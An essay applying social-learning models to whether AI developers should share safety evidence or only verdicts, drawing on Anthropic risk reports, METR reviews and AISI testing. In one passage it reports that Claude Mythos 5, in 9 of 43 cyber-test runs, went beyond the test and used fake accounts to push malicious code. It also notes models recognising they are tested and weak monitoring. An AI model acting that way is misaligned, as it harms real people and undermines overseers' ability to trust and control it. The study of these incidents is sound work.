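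The argument is by contradiction. All agents in a connected network learn at the same long-run speed, because each could do at least as well as any neighbour by imitating it. Suppose this speed were higher than private signals alone could support. Its neighbours' actions would then become far more reliable to each agent than its own evidence, and it would stop using that evidence. Once every agent did this, their actions would carry no new information, so they could not have been learning that fast. Huang and colleagues compare this to an old paradox about financial markets: if prices reflected all information, traders would have no reason to act on their own information, and it would never get into the prices.

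Their result is somewhat imprecise because it is general. If each signal is right 90% of the time, it limits any group to learning ten times as fast as one agent alone. A society of 1,000 would therefore lose at least 99% of its information. The limit doesn't constrain six AI developers, who would learn only six times as fast as one even if they pooled everything. Another of their calculations is more worrying for a small group. It covers agents who stand in a line and watch the neighbour on each side. In each of the first ten periods, these agents chose correctly less often than five agents sharing their signals would, however long the line was.

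*The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) shows that no set of strategies lets all the agents escape the limit. An agent's action is most likely to be right when it uses everything the agent has learned from others, but it tells others the most when it reflects only the agent's own evidence. Some agents, even most of them in a large group, can learn very fast, but only if others learn more slowly. If a few developers ignored their rivals and acted on their own tests alone, the rest could infer the results from their behaviour, but the few would learn no faster than they would in isolation.

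### When one source arrives by two routes

A choice between releasing and holding back reveals little about what a developer believes, but information can be lost even when developers reveal more. In the model in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2026), each agent acts once, after seeing the actions of some of those before it. Each action reveals the agent's exact belief, as if every developer announced the probability it gave to danger. Information is still lost, for a reason the paper calls confounding.

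Picture four developers, A, B, C and D, with one signal each. B and C both see the probability that A announced. D sees what B and C announced, but not A. In arrows, the information flows

A → B → D and A → C → D.

B's number combines the signals of A and B, and C's number combines those of A and C. If D adds the two at full weight, it counts A's signal twice. If it gives each half weight, it counts A's signal once but B's and C's only half each. The best compromise is a weight of two thirds on each, which counts A's signal one and a third times and B's and C's two thirds of a time each. D is then as accurate as if it had seen 3⅔ independent signals, although there are four, including its own. If D could also see A's number directly, it could subtract the duplicate and lose no accuracy.

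Losing a third of a signal hardly matters. But if there are 100 developers in the middle and all of them have seen A's announcement, D ends up less accurate than someone with five independent signals, even though 102 signals exist. Because every one of those 100 developers' announcements contains A's signal, D has to give each very little weight. Among AI developers, a single influential early assessment could have the same effect as A's signal if they had all taken it into account and outsiders had never seen it.

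Dasaratha and He also study agents who arrive in generations of K, each of whom sees some members of the generation before. They measure aggregative efficiency, the share of all private signals so far that an agent's belief effectively contains. Let each agent see d members of the previous generation, and let any two agents of the same generation have c of these in common. In the long run each generation adds

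1 + (d² − d)/(d² − d + c)

signals' worth of knowledge. That is less than two, whether the generation has three members or three thousand. With everyone visible to the next generation, six members add 1.83 signals between them, an efficiency of 31%.

The formula increases with d, the number of predecessors each agent sees, and decreases with c, the number that any two agents in a generation have in common. These effects can cancel exactly. In generations of three, if each agent sees two of its three predecessors, any two agents have one predecessor in common, and each generation adds 1⅔ signals. If each agent sees all three, each generation still adds 1⅔ signals, because the greater overlap offsets the benefit of the extra observation.

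Seeing further back helps little. Agents that can see several past generations add fewer than four signals per generation, however many generations they see. Seeing more lets one generation separate its sources, but its announcements then mix in more old information, which the next generation cannot fully separate.

In the model, efficiency goes to 100% if each newcomer also sees the private signal of just one member of the previous generation. The newcomer can then work out what that member had learned from others, subtract this from everyone else's announcements and recover nearly all the evidence. One leaked test result would probably not help an AI company as much, because the calculation requires everyone to be rational and to know exactly who has seen whom. Still, the result suggests that a little raw evidence can be far more informative than it would be alone when it helps to interpret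 everything else.

Confounding also requires several agents to act at the same time on a common source that later observers cannot see. Dasaratha and He show that no information is lost if every agent can see the one immediately before it. Developers that took turns publishing exact probabilities, with all the others reading them, would therefore learn as fast as if they had published their data.

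### Slower than what?

These results do not show that a developer would learn faster by ignoring its rivals. A Bayesian agent can always disregard what it sees others do, so on average the extra information cannot make its next decision worse. In the simulations by Harel and colleagues, agents in groups of 40 and 100 were wrong about 14% of the time in period 10. An agent alone with the same weak signals would have been wrong 31% and 38% of the time, respectively.

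The groupthink theorem does not show that large groups learn more slowly than small ones either. The ceiling on learning speed is higher for a hundred developers than for six, though either group may learn more slowly than its ceiling allows. In a laboratory experiment, *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), group size made no difference when people saw only one another's actions.

An observer does learn more slowly, however, when its sources watch others than when they keep to themselves. Suppose that Google watches Anthropic's releases while Anthropic ignores Google's. With normally distributed signals, Google learns as fast as if it saw 9/16 of Anthropic's private evidence, or 1.56 times as fast as on its own. If Anthropic starts watching Google too, Anthropic learns faster, but Google's speed falls to at most 1.37 times its speed alone. Google would then need more than 13 months to reach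 the certainty it used to reach in a year. Anthropic's actions now partly reflect Google's own, so Google learns less from them. Harel and colleagues proved that when one agent watches another, the first always learns more slowly if the second starts watching back, whatever the signals.

The gap widens with more agents. An observer who sees only the actions of many isolated agents still learns at a speed proportional to their number, so coarse actions alone don't explain the slow learning in the groupthink model. In the urn game, the developer who follows the first 100 is wrong 31% of the time because those 100 see one another's decisions. If they could not, the next developer could infer all 100 balls from their decisions and would be wrong about 2% of the time.

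Confounding produces the same kind of loss. An observer of six developers that have not seen anyone else's announcement has seven signals, counting its own. If all six first see an announcement from one earlier developer, which the observer does not see, there is more evidence in total, but the observer's information falls to the equivalent of 4.4 signals. The six benefit, since each now has two signals instead of one. Dasaratha and He apply this to companies, where an executive who sees every department learns more if the departments cannot see one another's work, but the staff learn less. A regulator or standards body that watched every AI developer would be in the executive's position.

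Developers can also learn more from another developer's decisions if it trusts its own tests too much. Harel and colleagues simulated 40 agents that each treated their own signals as twice as precise as they were, and knew that the others did the same. In period 2 they did very slightly worse than unbiased agents. From period 3 they did better, and by period 10 the bias had cut the error rate by about four percentage points. The agents' actions revealed more of what they had seen, and each agent gained more from this extra information than it lost by weighing the evidence wrongly.

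## The case that shared evidence can fix a wrong view

In the groupthink model, a wrong consensus eventually ends because every agent keeps receiving signals, whatever it does. But a developer that stops using a safeguard also stops getting most of its evidence about how well it works. If every developer stops using it, no more evidence arrives and the mistake can last indefinitely. This is lock-in, a wrong consensus that survives because the group no longer produces, or no longer heeds, the evidence that would correct it. Lock-in can happen even if everyone shares all their data, and in some models sharing makes it more likely.

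### How a group can lose the better method

The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers who have an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better or worse. Only testing the new one can show which. At first they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems better to them, so only the last two test the new one.

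Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse, so it is as strong a piece of evidence as one ball from the urn. Once all four researchers have seen both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone is now below 50%, so nobody tests the new treatment again. The probability of two misleading results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, they would still have favoured the new treatment, at 56%, and run another test.

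Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The model is a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler has to choose between two slot machines.

1. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
2. In each round, it uses whichever method it thinks better. Everyone knows that the old method succeeds 50% of the time. The new one succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and in the simulations the truth is 50.1%.
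3. Each agent sees the results of its own 1,000 trials and those of the agents it has a connection to, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
4. The run ends when all the agents use the old method, because no new evidence can then change their minds, or when all are more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

These agents see one another's data, unlike those in the groupthink model, who see only actions. The number of colleagues whose data each agent sees depends on the network. In a cycle, each agent has two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one member is also connected to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's data. In 10,000 runs for each group size, groups in a cycle found the better method most often and those in a complete network least often, though complete networks were much faster when they succeeded.

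Zollman also tried every possible network of up to six agents. With six agents, success rates were all between about 80% and 90%, and the more reliable networks generally took longer. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any connection would have split the group in two. This pattern, in which a less connected community reaches the truth more often but more slowly, became known as the Zollman effect.

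The trade-off between speed and reliability arises because chance bad results reach more agents in a densely connected network. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed methods in the complete six-member network as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have none left in the next round. A sparse network confines a run of bad results to a few agents, while others continue with the method and may later persuade them to return to it. It also confines good results, so agents learn slowly.

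In this model, the only mistake that can become permanent is rejecting a new method that is better. Agents who use a worse new method will find out, because using it produces the evidence. Similarly, a developer that wrongly trusts a safeguard may see it fail, perhaps disastrously, but one that wrongly abandons a safeguard will not see the attacks it would have stopped.

The usual historical example is the peptic ulcer. Some nineteenth-century doctors already suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. In most accounts, this careful study led researchers to concentrate on stomach acid for the next few decades. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found it again around 1980, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing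 that it causes most ulcers.

### Five developers try a new safeguard

Suppose a new safeguard stops 60% of attacks and the old one stops 50%. Five developers know the old safeguard's success rate but not the new one's, and each tests the new one against 10 attacks. Each developer drops the new safeguard if it stopped fewer than half the attacks in the trials that developer can see.

If the five developers pool their results, they have 50 trials and should expect about 30 successes. There is a 5.7% chance of fewer than 25, in which case all five drop the better safeguard and the trials end. If each developer judges alone, it has a 17% chance of getting fewer than five successes out of 10 and dropping the safeguard. The chance that all five do so is about 0.01%. A cycle, in which each developer also sees the results of two neighbours, lies between these cases.

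| Trials each developer sees | Chance that a given developer drops the better safeguard | Chance that all five drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own 10 | 17% | 0.01% |
| Its own and two neighbours', 30 in all | 10% | 0.7% |
| All 50 | 5.7% | 5.7% |

Pooling makes each developer about a third as likely to choose the worse safeguard, but it makes it about 450 times as likely that they all do. Without pooling, at least one developer will almost certainly still be using the better safeguard and learning about it. Developers using the worse one benefit only if they eventually hear of those results. If they never do, they will keep using it for good.

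Isolation also creates an immediate risk, because there is a 60% chance that at least one of the five isolated developers drops the better safeguard in the first round. In medicine, this would mean that some patients get a worse treatment than others. But when the hazard is shared, one badly protected developer can endanger everybody, even if the other four chose well.

### When sparse networks help

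This effect depends heavily on the simulation's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of them. With ten agents and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained less from sparse connections and lost far more time. With 100 agents and the original success rate of 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

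The effect was largest in small groups with little data and two methods that were hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that people should worry less about it in real communities, because many probably don't meet these conditions. Frontier AI may be an exception, since it has only a handful of developers and serious incidents are rare. The five developers above risk lock-in even though the safeguards differ by ten percentage points, because they have only 50 trials. The wrong choice can still matter when the gap is tiny, since a difference of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more failures in a million attacks.

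Still, collecting more data is a more sensible response to a shortage than sharing less. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion, or having some researchers keep investigating both options. Either would help the five developers. If each ran 20 trials before the group judged the safeguard, the chance of pooled results below 50% would fall from 5.7% to 1.7%. They could instead judge after 50 trials as before, with one developer committed to running 100 more if the group dropped the safeguard. The chance that the results would be below 50% both after the first 50 trials and after all 150 is about 0.3%. That is lower than the cycle's 0.7%, and all five developers would still see all the results.

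Simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) support the second remedy. Their agents usually choose the option with the best record but sometimes try the other one. In the versions that Rosenstock and colleagues reran, the cycle did better than the complete network when agents explored 5% of the time, and worse when they explored 35% of the time. So dense connections do harm when agents explore too little, and more exploration can remove that harm without secrecy.

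Experiments with people have had mixed results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) compared eight networks and found that groups did better in those that spread information quickly. An earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had found the opposite. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, produced both results by changing how agents learned. Groups did better in fast networks when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, and better in slow networks when agents copied whoever was doing best.

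In an experiment built around a data science competition, groups whose networks spread information more slowly found better solutions in every trial (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, 2020). But in a contest to write software for comparing genetic sequences, 733 programmers did better when they could see one another's intermediate work, although they tried a narrower range of approaches. Wu, Li and Evans, who describe this contest in *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), attribute the result to the problem being fairly simple and suspect that a complex one might have reversed it.

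Differences between a group's members also matter. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2023), in *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning*, simulated 1,000 agents working on a complex task. When all the agents had the same skills, more connections made the group's final result worse. When skills differed, agents valued the same solution differently, so they were slower to settle on one. Mixed groups did worse than uniform ones when agents had an average of four connections each, but better when the average was 40.

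Most of these studies are about finding a good solution among many, where people may stop searching once they have copied a decent one. That is more like designing a safeguard than estimating how large a danger is, so the results provide little evidence about whether developers should share the number of times a model has tried to escape.

### When the right answer changes

Zollman's agents try to learn a fact that stays the same. AI developers have a harder task, because a safeguard that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) studies a group that has to keep up with such changes.

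Their agents choose between two actions, one of which is better at any given time. Changes arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and after each one the two actions are equally likely to be the better one. Agents with a strong link between them always see each other's actions and payoffs. They quickly agree on the better action, and then nobody tries the other. When the world changes, they find out only if somebody takes the other action by mistake, which happens at a low rate ε. The long-run share of agents taking the better action is then at most

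1/2 + ε / (2(λ + ε)).

If a change happens once a year on average and somebody makes a useful mistake once in ten years, this comes to about 55%, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin, even though the agents share everything they know.

The remedy in this model is a weak link, which passes on information only occasionally. A group does best with one large, tightly connected core and a number of single agents around it, each with a weak link to the core. News reaches these outsiders slowly, so some of them are still using the other action when the world changes, and the core can learn from them. Under suitable conditions, the share of agents taking the better action approaches 100% as the group grows. Weakening links doesn't help by itself, since two agents joined by a weak link do worse than two joined by a strong one. The weak links have to bring in information from agents the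 core would otherwise not hear from.

For AI, the core might be the developers that already exchange findings, and the outsiders smaller labs or public institutes that use other safeguards and report occasionally. In the model, an agent cannot tell from its own payoff that its action has stopped being the better one, but a real developer may well notice when its safeguard begins to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues also reach nearly 100% only with a very large number of agents, and frontier AI has perhaps ten developers. The mechanism is most plausible for a safeguard that fails without anyone noticing, or for a discarded method that has become the better one but that nobody has rechecked.

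### Copying what seems to work

A group can also get stuck because its members copy whatever looks most successful. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of communities of 20 to 200 scientists. Each scientist ran experiments, shared data and built a theory, which was a small neural network that predicted the results. Scientists could also copy parts of one another's theories. Louis and Dubova measured how well each theory fitted the data the scientists had collected and how well it described the simulated world, which the scientists could not see.

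The scientists overestimated their theories even when they learned nothing from one another, and they overestimated them more when they had a stronger preference for copying apparent success. That preference improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36) but made the best quarter worse (−0.57), with almost no effect on the average. Predictions within a community became much more similar, so scientists got rid of poor theories but were less likely to find excellent ones. Louis and Dubova then used an optimiser to select community habits for maximum apparent success. Compared with randomly chosen habits, the selected ones ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success.

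AI developers could make the same mistake if they all adopted the safeguard that scored best on tests that happened to suit it. But they might gladly accept weaker safeguards at the best developers in exchange for stronger ones at the worst. Science depends mostly on its best ideas, and a bad theory in one laboratory does little harm elsewhere, whereas safety from a shared danger depends more on the weakest developer. Louis and Dubova say that copying success suits problems where avoiding failure matters most. Copying a rival's safeguards may therefore be good policy for a developer with poor ones, while developers with the best safeguards should keep looking for something better. But if no existing safeguard would work against a much more capable system, everyone's safety depends on someone finding one that would, and copying becomes dangerous because it narrows the search.

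Data from real research support the same conclusion. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene with a very large set of experiments run by robots. Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers with no author in common. Yet claims from close-knit communities were less likely to replicate. Among 2,493 claims supported by several papers, the odds of replicating were about six times as high for claims with the most independent teams as for those with the least independent teams. The ratio was almost the same when claims were compared by how independent their methods were.

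Danchev and colleagues did not study data sharing directly. The centralised communities in their study shared people and techniques, and would probably have repeated one another's errors even if they had never exchanged a result before publication. The data are also observational, so something else about these claims may explain part of the difference. The strongest predictor of replication was the amount of support in the literature. Claims reported in only one paper replicated 19% more often than chance would predict, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often. Additional evidence helped most when it came from people working separately.

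Li, Wu and Evans (2020), in *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse*, found a related pattern, first in physics and then across modern scholarship. More centralised collaboration went with a narrower range of ideas. They do not try to establish which causes which. Physicists may explore fewer ideas because they work with the same few colleagues, or they may work with those colleagues because they already share their interests.

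### What to delay, and what not to

If sharing can end exploration too soon, developers could each finish a round of trials before seeing anyone else's results, or exchange results with only a few others. Either would preserve some disagreement for a while, which would keep somebody testing each option. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), a single round of collaboration before copying began was enough for a fully connected group to outperform one arranged in a line. Both the best and the average solution improved, so a short delay can bring most of the benefit.

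Delay can also affect how much work developers choose to do. *Learning faster or more precisely?* (Wuggenig, 2014) models players who can wait for others to run costly experiments. When results take longer to arrive, some players run more experiments of their own, so connecting every player to every other may not be best, even if connections cost nothing.

Too much disagreement is also harmful, since a community that never settles on a view cannot act on what it has learned. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, therefore compare ways to keep a range of approaches in use only as long as it helps. Having funders spread grants over several approaches, for example, is more practical than persuading scientists to ignore their colleagues' results. In AI, a standards body or government institute could likewise pay one team to keep testing a safeguard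 that everyone else had dropped, without any developer having to withhold evidence.

Delaying an urgent warning lets preventable accidents happen. In the earlier example of six developers with the same hidden flaw and about one accident a year each, an immediate warning prevented every accident after the first. If the first developer waits three months to warn the others, on average 1.1 of those five will have their first accident in the meantime. Even a week's wait adds about 0.1. A small gain in the diversity of research cannot justify the delay when an accident could be catastrophic.

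A warning also doesn't usually carry the risk that Zollman described. A developer that hears of a rival's escaped model has a reason to run more tests, so the warning tends to produce evidence. Lock-in is a danger when the news persuades every developer to stop testing, as it might if one published trick for getting past a new safeguard led them all to abandon the safeguard. They could still share the trick immediately, as long as at least one developer kept testing the safeguard.

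The Zollman effect is therefore little reason for the Frontier Model Forum's members to withhold information about jailbreaks and other specific problems. It matters more for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed, because that body would probably have to choose its tests with little evidence, and its members might then stop using the methods it rejected.

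## Whether developers share evidence or only conclusions

The groupthink model's limit on the speed of learning applies only while members can't see each other's evidence. Most real disclosures reveal more than a decision but less than the raw data, and a competitor can infer much more from some than from others.

### From a release to a rerun

Suppose a developer draws 20 balls from the urn, 9 red and 11 white, which puts the odds at 2.25 to 1 in favour of the safe urn. The developer could disclose this result to a competitor in five ways, from least to most informative.

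1. It releases its model and says nothing. Suppose the competitor knows that the developer holds back only when it is at least 90% sure of danger. The release then shows that fewer than 13 balls were red. That happens 98% of the time with the safe urn but also 58% of the time with the dangerous one, so the release multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.7. A single white ball would multiply them by 1.5.
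2. It announces a verdict, "probably safe". If the developer goes by the majority of its 20 balls and tosses a coin when they tie, its verdict is right 81% of the time. The announcement therefore multiplies the odds of safety by 4.4, almost twice as much as the draws justify, because the competitor cannot tell how close the result was.
3. It publishes the score, 9 red out of 20. The competitor can now calculate the correct figure of 2.25.
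4. It publishes a full report, with its method and transcripts, which are records of what the model did and wrote in each run. Suppose the competitor reads them and finds that in six of the runs that ended well, the model had written that it was probably being tested. A dangerous model might have behaved well in those runs too, so the competitor discards them. That leaves 5 white balls and 9 red, or odds of 5 to 1 in favour of danger.
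5. It gives the competitor access to the model. The competitor can repeat the six spoiled runs in a more realistic setting, or design a test that the developer never thought of.

In the first three cases, the competitor has to trust the developer's tests. With a report, it can disagree with the developer about what the results mean, and with access it can find out who is right.

### Where real documents stand

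Real disclosures by AI developers fall at every level of this scale. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. A competitor that knew only of the slowdown could infer that something had worried the two companies, but not what they had seen or how bad it was.

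Verdicts are hard to compare because companies rarely define their terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the policies often set thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable conditions. Two companies that both say a model is below the threshold may therefore mean different things. Several of the companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so their verdicts partly reflect what others have already released. A developer that treats such a verdict as new evidence may be overlooking that its own earlier release influenced it.

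Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives much more than conclusions, but it expresses many of its conclusions in graded words. For example, it concludes that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is "very unlikely". The term roughly means a serious fault in a model's goals that affects its behaviour in most situations and that Anthropic has missed. Anthropic supports the conclusion with four claims, and rates the fault "unlikely" in two of them and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how far the four claims rely on the same evidence, and readers can't tell that from the grades alone.

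Changes in such grades are also hard to interpret. Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low" in August 2026 (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). A competitor can tell from this that Anthropic became more worried, but not whether its estimate of the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

A developer that reports only whether a number is above or below a threshold is sharing a conclusion more than evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August report described AI's effect on its research as a significant speed-up that had not reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that Anthropic might plausibly exceed it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up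 of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the same statement would have been equally true if the estimate had been 1.5.

One example of a full report covers a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by the UK institute AISI. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

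The score of 9 out of 43 is a failure rate of 21%, though with so few runs the true rate for that test could be between about 11% and 35%. The score alone doesn't show what the model did or why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the company investigated, examines one transcript closely and then discusses the other eight. AISI published an independent report at the same time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reports found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested but differed on why newer models had behaved better. The newer models might have had better training, or they might have realised more often that they were in a test.

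If Anthropic and AISI had published only their verdicts, other developers could have done little more than decide which to trust. With both reports, developers can look for evidence that would settle the matter, such as how the newer models behave in runs where they show no sign of suspecting a test. Developers can also check their own models for the same problem.

Access to the models themselves is rarer. For the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The study examined the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might escape the companies' control. The access let METR run its own tests on all the models. The four companies did not get the same access to one another's models, and learned what METR was able to publish.

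### Counting verdicts

Outsiders who hear several verdicts may simply count them. Suppose developers A and B each draw 11 white balls and 9 red, while C draws 4 white and 16 red. A and B announce "safe" and C announces "dangerous", so the count is two to one for "safe".

A competitor that applies Bayes' rule to these verdicts does no better. If it knows that each developer drew 20 balls, C's verdict cancels one of the others, and the remaining "safe" leaves the odds at 4.4 to 1 in favour of safety. But the three developers together drew 26 white balls and 34 red, and the surplus of eight reds puts the odds at 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1, in favour of danger. The competitor reasons correctly but puts the chance of danger at 19%, when the evidence justifies 96%. The verdicts don't show that A and B had almost balanced evidence, while C's draws alone put the odds of danger at 130 to 1.

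Cases as bad as this are unusual. If three developers each draw 20 balls, the majority of their verdicts will be wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 6% for a verdict based on the pooled draws. Counting verdicts is therefore only a little less accurate on average. It does the most damage, and sharing evidence would help most, when one developer has strong evidence of a danger and the others have seen almost nothing either way.

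The developers could prevent this error without publishing their draws. If A and B each announced a 31% chance of danger and C announced 99.2%, a competitor could convert these figures to odds, multiply them and get 26 to 1 in favor of danger. A probability reveals much less about a company's technology than a transcript does, so sharing probabilities may be a good compromise when the details are sensitive.

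Sharing only probabilities works only if the competitor knows where they came from. If A and B had both reported on the same 20 draws, the real total would be 15 white and 25 red, and the correct odds would be 58 to 1. C might also have been pessimistic before it drew any balls, or might treat a red ball as stronger evidence than A and B do. Real developers differ on both points, so they need at least some of the reasoning behind a number.

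### What withheld evidence changed

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it doesn't publish everything because some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. METR's reviews offer a rare chance to compare what a reader concludes from the full evidence with what the public version suggests.

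In the clearest case, from October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's August risk report for METR after reading the internal version (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's verdict that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor that reasoned correctly from the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

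Jurkovic and colleagues also gave a different reason for the verdict, attributing the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reason matters more to other developers than the verdict does. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, a competitor should copy the monitoring and can expect it to help with the next model. If the risk is low because the models are still too weak, the verdict might not hold for the next release, and there is much less to copy.

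The review also had limits. It was fairly brief and drew only on the internal report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced the same month. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers still had to rely on METR's account of what the withheld examples contained.

METR had agreed with Anthropic for different reasons once before. In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development as "very low", relying partly on a survey about how its models were being used. METR (2026) found the survey's sample too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence. It also noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed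 because of other evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a major field.

The miscounted answer is a small mistake, but nobody could have found it if only the conclusion had been shared. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, it read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A competitor reading the published report can't see those passages or ask questions, so it learns less.

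In November METR published two more assessments. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The other assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and had interviewed researchers. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

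METR could publish its main conclusions about research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential material that might help other developers move faster. So Anthropic most wants to keep this evidence from its competitors, who are also the readers who could compare it with their own.

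Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. More readers would have been especially useful here because they could have offered other interpretations. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. In terms of the urn, a competitor learns from the table that METR saw more balls, but not what colour they were. The competitor still cannot update its estimate, but it knows not to treat the visible balls as the whole sample.

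### How people use one another's choices

The urn calculations assume perfect reasoning, which shouldn't be expected of companies. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov and colleagues tested 606 people with almost the same urn. Six of its ten balls were one colour and four were another, and participants had to guess the majority colour. In each of a game's 20 rounds, they guessed, then privately drew a ball and put it back. They earned $20 if a randomly selected guess was right and $5 if it was wrong.

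The game had six versions, which differed in group size and in what participants saw of the others' earlier rounds. The table gives the accuracy that Agranov and colleagues calculated for people who reason perfectly, guess honestly and know that everyone else does the same.

| Group size | What each person sees besides their own draws | Predicted accuracy in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 81% |
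| 4 | Others' guesses | 86% |
| 8 | Others' guesses | 90% |
| 4 | Others' draws and guesses | 96% |
| 8 | Others' draws | Over 99% |
| 8 | Others' draws and guesses | Over 99% |

Real participants also learned from one another's guesses. In groups of eight, participants who saw only the others' guesses were right more often in round 13 than people working alone were in round 20. Participants who saw the others' draws did better still, though they fell well short of the predicted 99%.

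When participants saw both draws and guesses, groups of eight were right about 10% more often than groups of four. When they saw only guesses, group size made no detectable difference. This resembles the groupthink theorem, but Agranov and colleagues call the comparison loose because the theorem is about the very long run. Perfect reasoners would have gained only four percentage points from the larger group by the last round, so the experiment is a weak test of the theorem. It is better evidence that people benefit from a larger group when they can see the other members' draws.

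The most surprising result came from comparing the two versions in which groups of eight saw all the draws, one with other participants' guesses and one without. The guesses contained no extra information about the urn, so a perfect reasoner would have ignored them. Yet participants who saw them were right about 5% more often and agreed about 10% more. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced between the two colours. In those cases, 79% of their own guesses matched the colour the draws favoured, compared with 73% for participants who saw only draws.

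So other people's conclusions can be useful even to readers who have all the evidence, because they help readers catch their own mistakes. They may help even more with a long safety report than with a tally of coloured balls. But the participants earned nothing by persuading others that the urn was red, whereas a developer usually wants others to believe that its model is safe.

Other experiments had less encouraging results. In one by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), groups of four people made their choices at the same time, after seeing what earlier groups had done. *Learning Through Imitation* describes it as one of the first settings in which watching others did harm on average. Participants would have done much better by ignoring everyone else and relying on their own information.

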